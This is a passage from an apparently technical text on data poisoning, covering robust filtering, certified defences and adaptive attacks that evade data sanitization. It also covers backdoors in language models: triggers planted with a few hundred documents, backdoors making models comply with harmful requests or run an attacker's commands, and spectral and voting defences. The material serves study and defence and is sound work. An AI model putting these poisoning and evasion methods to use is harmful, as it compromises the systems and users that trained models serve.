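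Filtering each language separately would protect the French emails from this mistake, but it would also help an attacker who targets one group. If French emails make up 2% of the clean data and an attacker adds half as many fake ones, a third of the French data is poisoned. Verified French emails are a better remedy because they show how much that group naturally varies.

A validation set from the poisoned source can favour the wrong model. In the earlier example, 95% of the data follow a slope of 2 and the other 5% have x = 1 and y = −38. If the validation data have the same mixture, the average loss ½(w·x − y)² is 40 at the correct slope and 38 at a slope of 0. On verified data, the losses are 0 and 2. A model that does well on validation data but badly on verified data is a warning sign. The verified set must be large enough to show the difference. With 300 examples and a true error of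 3%, the measured error has a standard error of about one percentage point.

### The eigenvalue that remains

After the filter stops, the company should compute the largest eigenvalue of the surviving examples' gradients at the final parameters. If the clean gradients have variance 1 and this eigenvalue is 1 + λ, the certificate lemma bounds the error of the average gradient by 3δ + √(2ελ). With ε = 5% and δ = 0.11, as in the earlier Gaussian example, an eigenvalue of 3 gives a bound of 0.78.

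A filter that runs for a fixed number of rounds can stop with an eigenvalue of any size, so finishing is not evidence that it worked. A small eigenvalue is reassuring only if the clean data passed the previous check, because δ comes from the assumptions about that data. A small eigenvalue also does not rule out an adversary who deleted clean examples, since deletion can lower the variance.

### Refitting with different values of ε

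A defence that underestimates ε can fail completely. If 5% of the data is poisoned and a trimmed mean drops only 1% from each end, the remaining poison can move the estimate any distance. Overestimating ε usually does less harm, but the harm depends on the clean data. For clean normal data, trimming 20% from each end requires only about 14% more examples to match the accuracy of the mean. Heavy trimming also biases the estimate if the clean data is skewed.

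The table shows trimmed means for two large data sets. In the first, 95% of the values come from N(0, 1) and 5% are poisoned values equal to 10. The second consists of exponential waiting times with mean 1 and has no poisoned values.

| Share trimmed from each end | Poisoned normal data, true mean 0 | Clean waiting times, true mean 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 1% | 0.44 | 0.96 |
| 2.5% | 0.32 | 0.93 |
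| 5% | 0.11 | 0.89 |
| 10% | 0.09 | 0.83 |
| 20% | 0.08 | 0.76 |

In the first column, the estimate falls quickly until the trimming has removed all the poison, then levels off. In the second, it keeps drifting because each increase in trimming removes more of the long upper tail. If the estimate never levels off, the company should suspect its assumptions before it suspects an attacker. An adversary can also make the bend in the curve less distinct by spreading the poison out, so a smooth curve does not show that the data are clean.

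Assuming a larger ε also raises the filter's limit on the eigenvalue, from 1.45 at 5% to 1.97 at 20%. If the true share is 5% and all the poison sits at one point, the higher limit allows the mean to be off by 0.23, rather than 0.16, before the filter deletes anything.

### Error bars when ε is unknown

Diakonikolas, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Robust Confidence Sets in High Dimensions*, show that not knowing ε matters much more for error bars than for the estimate itself. They study the mean of a Gaussian with identity covariance under Huber contamination. An estimator can reach the best possible error, of order √(d/n) + ε, in polynomial time without knowing ε. A confidence set is a region that must contain the true mean with a stated probability. If ε is known, its diameter can be of the same order. If we know only that ε is at most 5%, the best possible diameter is of order

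1/√log(n/d) + 1/√log(1/ε)

With a million examples, 100 dimensions, ε = 1% and the constants set to 1, the diameter is about 0.02 if ε is known and 0.8 if it is not. When ε is unknown, the diameter is still 0.33 even if the data are completely clean.

The set must be this wide because clean data can look like contaminated data from another distribution. Suppose a million values look like a sample from N(0, 1). They might instead be 95% draws from N(0.01, 1) and 5% poison chosen to hide the difference. Poison can only add values, so this explanation fails only where the draws from N(0.01, 1) would already outnumber the values expected from N(0, 1), which happens above about 5.1. A million draws from N(0, 1) have about a one in seven chance of including a value that large. We therefore cannot rule out a mean of 0.01, although the ordinary random error is only 0.001. To rule out a mean of 0.005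 this way, we would need enough data to include values above 10.3, or about 10²⁴ draws.

In one dimension, Luo and Gao had already built an interval that adapts to ε by using the tails of the data. An adversary who only adds points cannot remove clean ones from the tails, so a low quantile gives a lower limit on the mean whatever ε is, and a high quantile gives an upper limit. For a million clean values and 95% coverage, the formula gives an interval about 0.9 wide. Taking the median and allowing for its worst bias at ε = 5% gives an interval about 0.14 wide, which is also valid for every smaller ε. At realistic sample sizes, it is therefore better to assume a cautious upper limit on ε than to use the adaptive interval.

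When the number of dimensions d is large, the best set also takes too long to compute, because it combines such limits over every direction. Diakonikolas and colleagues prove that a statistical query algorithm needs either exponentially many queries or a tolerance of d^(−Ω(m)) to reach a diameter of 1/√m. Simulating queries that precise takes a number of examples equal to d raised to a power of order m. They also give an algorithm with matching requirements, which starts from a robust estimate and uses linear programming to look for weights on the examples that make their first m moments agree with a Gaussian's. For 100 dimensions and a diameter of ¼, m is 16, and if the constant in the exponent is 1, the algorithm needs 10³² examples.

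### Certificates for data cleaning

The last check is to attack the defence, assuming the attacker knows the clean data, the code and every setting. Even if this attack fails, a better one may succeed. *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (Steinhardt, Koh and Liang, 2017) addresses this problem for one class of defences by computing an upper limit on the harm any attack could do.

In their setting there are n clean examples, and the attacker adds κn poisoned ones. They report κ as the percentage of poison, so "30% poison" means that 23% of the final data is poisoned. The defender deletes every example outside a permitted set F and trains on the rest with a convex loss. Suppose first that the attacker cannot influence F.

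The bound starts from the average training loss on the clean examples, which is close to the expected loss on new data if the data set is large and the model does not overfit. Adding the loss on the surviving poison can only increase it, because losses are never negative. The trained model minimizes this combined loss, so its value there is no greater than at any other θ. This step assumes that the cleaning hardly affects the clean data. Whatever the attacker adds, the loss of the trained model is therefore at most about

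U(θ) = (average clean loss at θ) + κ · (largest loss at θ of any example in F)

This holds for every θ, so we can look for the θ that gives the smallest bound. The search also produces an attack:

1. Start with all parameters at zero.
2. Find the permitted example with the highest loss at the current θ, and add it to the attack.
3. Compute U(θ) and keep the smallest value found so far.
4. Take a gradient step on the average clean loss plus κ times the loss on that example, and return to step 2 until the attack has κn examples.

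A model trained on the clean data plus this attack's points has a loss on all of that data, and this loss is a lower limit on the loss the best attack can cause. Steinhardt and colleagues prove that the gap between the lower and upper limits shrinks as the data set grows.

For example, suppose the clean inputs are 1 or −1, each label is the sign of x, the loss is the hinge loss, and κ = 3%. If F allows inputs between −1 and 1, U is smallest at a weight of 1, where it equals 0.03 · 2 = 0.06. Each misclassified example has a loss of at least 1, so no attack can push the error above about 6%. If F allows inputs up to 50, the smallest value of U is 1.03, which is useless as a bound. An attack can in fact do this much damage, since poison at x = 50 with label −1 gives a fitted weight of −0.02, which misclassifies every clean example.

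The experiments used a support vector machine and a defence that deleted points too far from the centre of their class, either in straight-line distance or along the line joining the two centres. An "oracle" version of the defence used the true centres, while a realistic version estimated them from the poisoned data.

| Data set | Error with no poison | Poison added | Highest error found, true centres | Certified limit, true centres | Highest error found, estimated centres |
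|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, digits 1 and 7 | 1% | 30% | 4% or less | 7% | 40% |
| Dogfish, photos of dogs and fish | 1% | 30% | 4% or less | 10% | 22% |
| IMDB, film reviews | 12% | 3% | 23% | well above the attack | not tested |

The fourth data set, the Enron emails, was also much easier to attack than the images. On both text data sets the attack fell well short of the upper limit, partly because word counts must be whole numbers and the upper limit was calculated without that restriction. IMDB has 89,527 distinct words, most of them irrelevant to whether a review is positive, so the attacker has a lot of room inside F, as with the wide input range in the example.

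When the defence estimates the centres, the attacker can also move F. The attack on the digits put nearly all the poison in one place, which shifted the estimated centre of one class and rotated the line between the two centres. The defence then accepted poison far outside the original F. The bound on the loss for the digits was still only 0.12 at up to 5% poison.

Steinhardt and colleagues intended the certificate for comparing defences at the design stage, because computing it requires clean data. It does not cover neural networks, because their training is non-convex and an attacker could steer it to a bad minimum.

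### Attacks adapted to the defence

A common rule for cleaning data deletes examples that are far from their nearest neighbours. If the rule uses the distance to the fifth-nearest neighbour, it deletes a single extreme example. But if the attacker submits six identical copies of that example, each copy has five neighbours at distance zero, and the rule keeps them all.

*Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (2018; journal version Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2021) develops this idea into attacks on five defences. One is the nearest-neighbour rule. The others delete examples that are far from their class centre, far from that centre along the line between the class centres, badly fitted by a first model, or far outside the main directions of the data. Despite these defences, adding poison equal to 3% of the clean data raised the error from 3% to 24% on the Enron emails,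 where it took about 124 poisoned emails, and from 12% to 29% on IMDB.

The attacks concentrate the poison on a few distinct points. Koh and colleagues prove that for support vector machines and logistic regression with two classes, one point per class is enough to reproduce the effect of any attack if the permitted set for each class is convex. One of their attacks, which is slow, moves these points by gradient steps that increase the test loss. The other two first choose decoy parameters that have high test error but low training loss, and then search for poison that would lead training to those parameters. Since the decoy can fit the poison well, deleting the examples with the highest loss does not remove the poison.

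The 2017 attack could not get past a defence that deletes badly fitted examples until Koh and colleagues adapted it to use decoys. They also report that common cleaning rules defeated all the existing attacks they tested, none of which was designed to evade such rules. A company that had tested its cleaning only against those attacks would have judged it safe, yet attacks designed to evade the same kind of cleaning raise the error on the Enron emails to 24%.

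Koh and colleagues found that a stronger penalty on large weights can make a model easier to attack, even though it limits the effect of any one example. This is because the penalty makes the model less able to fit the poisoned examples without changing its other predictions.

Both papers are now mainly of historical interest as tests of particular cleaning rules. The 2017 paper called for outlier removal that is itself robust to poison, and filters now provide this under stated conditions. The fifth defence relies on the main directions of the data, so a tight group of poisoned points can pull one of those directions towards itself and escape deletion. A filter instead treats excess variance along that direction as the sign of an attack.

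Adaptive attacks are still necessary because software rarely matches the algorithm in the theorem. In Sever's experiments, some poison became active only after the filter had removed other poison, and two rounds of filtering missed it. A defender who adds a third round has to design new attacks against the changed defence.

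## Neural networks and language models

The guarantees and checks described so far mostly concern a model's average error on clean data, which some attackers do not try to raise. They may instead plant a backdoor, which is behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger, such as an unusual phrase or a small mark on an image. The survey *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes backdoor attacks, which leave accuracy on clean inputs unchanged, from attacks that degrade overall performance.

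### Why a tiny corrupted share can be enough

Suppose the trigger appears in one in a billion clean inputs, and the backdoor raises the loss on each of those by 10. The average clean loss then rises by 10⁻⁸, far too little for a bound of order σ√ε to rule out.

Let p be the share of clean examples that contain the trigger, and suppose every poisoned example contains it. Among the training examples with the trigger, the poisoned share is

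ε / (ε + (1 − ε)p)

If ε is one in a million and p is one in a billion, the attacker supplies 99.9% of the training examples that contain the trigger. If the attacker invents a phrase that nobody else uses, the share is 100%. An attacker who corrupts a tiny share of the whole data set can therefore supply nearly everything the model learns about the trigger.

This is consistent with the theory. Kearns and Li showed that no ordinary classifier can guarantee a clean error below about ε under malicious noise. When ε is one in a million, that error is a thousand times the share of clean inputs that contain the trigger, so a model can be wrong on every input with the trigger and still meet the best possible guarantee. A defender who knew the trigger could delete the examples that contain it, but there are too many possible triggers to check.

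Linear regression shows why more clean data may not help. Suppose each example has a feature x and a second feature t, which is 1 if the trigger is present and 0 otherwise. Clean examples have x = 1 or x = −1, t = 0 and y = 2x, while poisoned ones have t = 1 and y = 2x + 10. The model w·x + b·t fits every example exactly at w = 2 and b = 10, for any poisoned fraction ε. A clean example's gradient with respect to b is proportional to its residual times t, which is zero, so clean examples never push b toward 0.

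Now suppose training passes through the data once, one example at a time, with step size 0.01, and the clean examples keep w close to 2. Each poisoned example closes 1% of the gap between b and 10. After 100 poisoned examples b is about 6.3, and after 250 it is about 9.2, whether there are a thousand clean examples or a billion. In this model, b therefore depends on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the data. In a neural network, inputs with and without the trigger share parameters, so clean training may also weaken a backdoor, though only experiments can show by how much.

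### The 250-document study

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge collection of text, mostly from the web. Earlier studies of poisoning at this stage assumed that the attacker controlled a fixed share of the text, such as 0.1%, which would be 260 million tokens for the largest model discussed below. Souly, Rando and colleagues instead fixed the number of poisoned documents in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025).

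They trained models of four sizes from scratch on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common estimate of the most compute-efficient amount. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice that amount, so the data sets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. Each data set contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions. They trained each combination with three random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

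The planted behaviour was to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. To measure success, the researchers had each model continue 300 held-out texts, with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the continuations. Perplexity is the exponential of the average −log(probability) per token, so it is high for text that is hard to predict. They counted a perplexity increase of more than 50 as a successful attack.

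With 250 documents, the increase exceeded 200 by the end of training at every size, but the attack failed with 100. The 250 documents are a small share of the tokens, as the table shows.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Poisoned share of tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% |

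The backdoor also appeared at a similar point in each run, after the model had seen about the same number of poisoned documents.

Souly and colleagues also resumed the pretraining of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and planted a backdoor that switched its output from English to German. They varied the share of poisoned examples between 0.1% and 5%, and the attack's success again depended on the number of poisoned examples the model had seen. Putting more of them in each batch made the attack less efficient, perhaps because the model needs enough separate updates to learn the behaviour.

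The same pattern held in fine-tuning, the later training on a smaller data set that turns a pretrained model into an assistant. Here the planted behaviour was to comply with harmful requests when the trigger was present. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed the success rate, and the model still refused such requests without the trigger. For GPT-3.5-turbo and the language switch, between 50 and 90 poisoned examples gave a success rate above 80% at all three data set sizes. The learning rate, which corresponds to the step size, mattered more. Raising it 16-fold cut the number of poisoned examples needed from 90 to 20.

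Souly and colleagues tested only a few behaviours and note that more complex ones may need more data. They did not test whether the backdoors would survive realistic safety training. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cautions that producing gibberish is much simpler than stealing data, and that the largest model in the study was far smaller than the leading commercial ones.

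### Does a backdoor survive further training?

In Souly and colleagues' experiments, further pretraining on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor. In fine-tuning, when all the poisoned data came first, enough clean data afterwards brought the attack's success rate close to zero. Training directly against the planted behaviour worked much faster. After 100 examples of German questions with English answers, the backdoor in GPT-3.5-turbo worked less than 30% of the time, and similar training almost eliminated it in Pythia. But a defender has to know or guess the planted behaviour to choose such examples.

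Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a more dangerous behaviour, running an attacker's command on the user's computer. They poisoned 0.1% of a pretraining set of 100 billion tokens, then used only clean data to train the models as agents that operate a computer, through supervised fine-tuning, training on human preferences and reinforcement learning. The table gives the share of triggered prompts on which a model, after this training, produced the command at least once in 32 attempts.

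| Parameters | Trigger that occurs in the user's own requests | Trigger that the attacker has to insert |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

Without the trigger, the models produced the command in at most 0.06% of attempts. The 4-billion-parameter models scored 58.5% on general benchmarks, and an unpoisoned model scored 58.3%. The backdoor hardly showed before fine-tuning, because the models had not yet learned the format in which agents receive requests, so a test of the pretrained model alone would probably have missed it.

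These results show that ordinary clean training does not reliably remove a backdoor, and that the larger models were more vulnerable than the smaller ones. They do not show that 250 documents would be enough to produce this behaviour. At 0.1%, the poison amounted to about 500,000 documents. When trained on 2,500 poisoned documents, the largest model produced the command on only 1.4% of prompts containing the trigger, in a single training run. All three model sizes were trained on the same amount of text, so the experiment does not test whether the required number of documents stays constant as data sets grow.

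An attacker's documents also have to reach the training set. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* that attackers can achieve this through the public discussion sections of web pages, and they provide a way to estimate how much planted text remains after crawling and filtering.

### When clean data strengthens a backdoor

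Adding clean data from a safe source lowers ε, which helps against attacks on average error. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński et al., 2026) found that it can also strengthen a backdoor. In one experiment, a small network was trained on correctly labelled handwritten images of the digits 5, 6, 8 and 9, along with 500 poisoned images of 0 to 4 that had a white patch in the corner and the label 7. The network classified 9.8% of new images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 as 7 when they had the patch. Adding 9,000 correctly labelled images of 0 to 4 without the patch to the training data raised this to 60.5%.

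Adding clean data also made poisoning more successful when a language model was fine-tuned to answer in German after a trigger. The success rate was zero with 5,000 poisoned examples alone and 72% with 100,000 clean examples added. With the training set fixed at 30,000 examples, success peaked at 58.7% with 30% poison and fell to zero when all the data was poisoned.

Clarke and colleagues explain this with a regression model, which can be illustrated with a smaller version. Suppose the model predicts the strength of the planted behaviour as 3a + b, where 3a is the task's contribution and b is the trigger's. If every training example is poisoned and has strength 1, any a and b with 3a + b = 1 will fit. A slight penalty on large weights selects a = 0.3 and b = 0.1, so the trigger alone contributes only 0.1. Adding a clean example of the same task, with no trigger and strength 0, requires 3a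 = 0. The fit is then a = 0 and b = 1, so the trigger alone produces the full behaviour.

The effect is strongest when the clean examples closely resemble the poisoned ones except for the trigger and the planted behaviour. It also requires a minimum number of poisoned examples. A defender who tests a suspicious data set by training on it alone may therefore find nothing wrong, even though training on a mix of the same data and clean data would create a backdoor.

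### Filtering hidden representations

*Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (Tran, Li and Mądry, 2018) adapted the filter to image classifiers. A neural network processes an image in layers, and the numbers in one of the later layers form its hidden representation of the image.

1. Train the network on the suspect data.
2. For each label, collect the hidden representations of the images with that label and subtract their mean.
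3. Find the direction of greatest variance, and score each image by its squared projection onto that direction.
4. Delete the images with the highest scores, one and a half times as many as the assumed number of poisoned ones, and retrain from scratch.

Treating each label separately makes poisoned images easier to find. In tests on CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small photographs in ten classes, 250 poisoned images were 0.5% of the data but about 5% of the images with the target label. Because the trigger predicts the attacker's label well, training amplifies it, which makes poisoned images stand out in the hidden representation even when they do not stand out as raw pixels.

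Tran and colleagues prove that the top direction separates the two groups if each has variance at most σ² in every direction and their means are at least

σ√(6/ε)

apart, where ε is the corrupted share within the label. At 5% this is about 11σ.

In experiments by Tran and colleagues, the backdoor worked on about 90% of triggered test images, while accuracy on clean images stayed at 92–93%, the same as without poison. After one round of deletion and retraining, the network's error rate on triggered images was within one percentage point of the rate for a network trained on clean data. They also tried robust training methods designed to protect average accuracy, but these could not reliably find the poisoned images.

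The method can fail if clean representations naturally vary a lot. For clean bird images, the largest singular value of the representations was 1,194, and poison raised it only to 1,613, so a weaker signal could have gone unnoticed. Suppose clean representations have variance 100 in one direction and 1 in all the others, and 5% of the data is poison at distance 8 in one of those other directions. The poison raises the variance there to only about 4, so the filter picks the direction with variance 100 instead. One remedy is to estimate the clean covariance robustly and rescale the data so that this covariance becomes the identity. The direction that had variance 100 then has variance of about 1, and the poisoned direction has the largest variance, at about 4. But robust covariance estimation needs on the order of d²/ε² examples, where d is the number of dimensions and ε is the fraction of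 poisoned data. With d = 64, ε = 5% and the constant set to 1, that is 1.6 million examples, while a CIFAR-10 class has 5,000.

Pretraining text has no labels to divide it into groups this way. With 250 poisoned documents in the largest of Souly and colleagues' data sets, the poisoned fraction ε is 0.00016% and the required separation is about 1,900σ. If a representation has 5,000 dimensions with variance σ² in each, a typical clean point is only about 70σ from the mean. This proof therefore offers no protection unless the defender can first narrow the search to a much smaller group of documents.

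### Voting across separate models

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) describes a defense that works without identifying the poisoned examples. The method divides the training data into k parts, assigning each example based only on its own content. It trains one model deterministically on each part and classifies an input by a vote among the k models.

Suppose class A gets n_A votes and the runner-up B gets n_B. Adding or deleting one training example changes one part of the data, and therefore at most one vote. At worst that vote moves from A to B, which reduces A's lead by 2. After ρ such changes, A's lead is still at least

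n_A − n_B − 2ρ

so A wins whenever ρ is less than half the original lead. (It also wins when ρ is exactly half, if ties go to A.) For example, if 1,000 of 1,200 models vote for A and 200 for B, the prediction survives any 399 additions or deletions. Replacing an example counts as one deletion and one addition, so it also survives 199 replacements, the kind of change that strong contamination allows. Because no lead can exceed k, the vote can never tolerate more than k/2 changes.

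The defender can count the votes of models trained on the data received. If that data differs from the clean data by at most ρ additions and deletions, training on the clean data would have given the same prediction, though that prediction may be wrong. The proof makes no assumption about the distribution, the loss function or the number of dimensions. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes that the proof also covers backdoors, as long as the trigger would not fool models trained on clean data.

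The method is less accurate because each model sees only one part of the data. The table shows Levine and Feizi's results, with total training times calculated from their figures for one model on a single graphics processor.

| Data set | Number of models | Accuracy | Changes tolerated for at least half of the test images | Total training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 95.9% | 448 | 6.6 hours |
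| MNIST | 3,000 | 93.4% | 509 | 13.5 hours |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 70.2% | 9 | 1.2 hours |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 55.7% | 5 | 2.4 hours |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 44.5% | not reached | 5 hours |

On CIFAR-10, the best of these tolerates nine changes in 50,000 images and is more than 20 percentage points less accurate than an ordinary network. If the adversary can only change labels, every model can also learn from all the images without their labels. With 1,000 models, the vote then tolerates 392 changed labels on CIFAR-10 at 89% accuracy.

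*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) strengthens the certificate by using each example to train several models. In 2026, Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, in *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, still described partition voting as the state of the art among certified defences against general poisoning. They improved it for changed labels by calculating how many changes each model can withstand. The basic proof assumes that a single change flips a model's vote. Suppose ten models vote 8 to 2, and each would need 40 changed labels to switch. The adversary must switch at least three models, which takes 120 changes rather than the 3 assumed by the basic proof. On CIFAR-10, ten models with this calculation tolerated up to 26.5% more changed labels in the median case than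 1,000 models with the basic proof. However, the calculation is exact only for idealised, infinitely wide networks.

Other certificates also require a lot of computation. *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (2026) uses 10,000 models for MNIST and 1,000 for CIFAR-10.

Dividing the training data among separate models would be impractical for a language model. To tolerate 250 added documents, we need at least 500 models, even if they all agree. Dividing 260 billion tokens among them leaves 520 million tokens each. At 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough for a model with 26 million parameters, 1/500 the size of the original.

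### Assumptions that fail at scale

The filter's guarantees require conditions that large networks rarely meet. Their losses are not convex, so Sever's theorem guarantees only an approximate critical point. They also have too few training examples. If clean gradients have bounded variance, the filter needs on the order of d/ε examples, ignoring a logarithmic factor. For d = 13 billion parameters and ε = 0.00016%, that is about 8 · 10¹⁵ examples, while the whole training set has 2.6 · 10¹¹ tokens.

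Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, studied how the other kind of attack, on average error, depends on such conditions. Let H be the matrix of second derivatives of the clean loss at its minimum, and let g be the average poisoned gradient there. If the losses are smooth and H has no zero eigenvalues, a small corrupted share moves the minimum by about −εH⁻¹g, and the clean loss rises by about

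(ε²/2) gᵀH⁻¹g

Halving ε should therefore cut the damage to a quarter. But in the pretraining runs, the relative rise in clean perplexity was proportional to a non-integer power of ε, and the exponent changed with model size and training time.

Heavy-tailed data can produce such powers. Suppose the probability that a clean value exceeds u falls as u^(−q), and we clip values at τ. Clipping clean values causes an error of order τ^(1 − q), and the remaining poison causes an error of order ετ. These are equal at τ = ε^(−1/q), which makes the error of order ε^(1 − 1/q) and the excess loss of order ε^(2 − 2/q). In Halder and colleagues' regression model, this rate holds when data is plentiful. If the number of dimensions grows in proportion to the number of examples, the rate becomes ε^(q/(q + 2)). With q = 4, ε = 0.1% and the constants set to 1, the excess loss is about 0.00003 at the first rate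 and 0.01 at the second. Halder and colleagues only hypothesize a link between this model and language model training.

The theory also assumes that all clean data comes from a single distribution, but web text comes from many sources, and some subjects appear in only a few hundred documents. A filter can wrongly flag these documents as poisoned, as in the example of the French emails.

### Is worst-case theory the right guide?

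One argument for worst-case theory is that it already allowed for the 250-document result, because its bounds on average error don't protect a small group of inputs on which the attacker supplies most of the data. The belief that an attacker needs a fixed percentage of a huge data set came from earlier experiments. The attacker can also choose the trigger, the behaviour and the documents, so a defence that works against typical noise offers little reassurance. Partition voting shows that a worst-case guarantee can hold for a neural network without any assumption about the clean data.

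A critic can reply that these guarantees are too pessimistic. The basic voting proof assumes that one changed label can flip a model's vote, though it may take dozens. The theory also leaves out later training, which weakened several of the planted behaviours. Its error bounds concern a quantity that a backdoor attacker has no reason to change. And ε is a poor measure of danger when an attack's success depends mainly on the number of poisoned documents and can rise even as clean data dilutes them.

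The evidence supports the critic's point about the target more than the point about pessimism. Hu and colleagues' backdoor survived three kinds of clean training, so later training can't be relied on to remove poison. For backdoors, the number of documents an outsider could add is a more useful measure than their share of the data. Hu and colleagues recommend paying more attention to where pretraining data comes from, but they consider it more practical to check an agent's commands before they run, by restricting its permissions or asking a person to confirm risky steps. These checks work even when the trigger is unknown, but they are less useful when the harm is in the output itself, such as a subtle flaw in a program the model writes.
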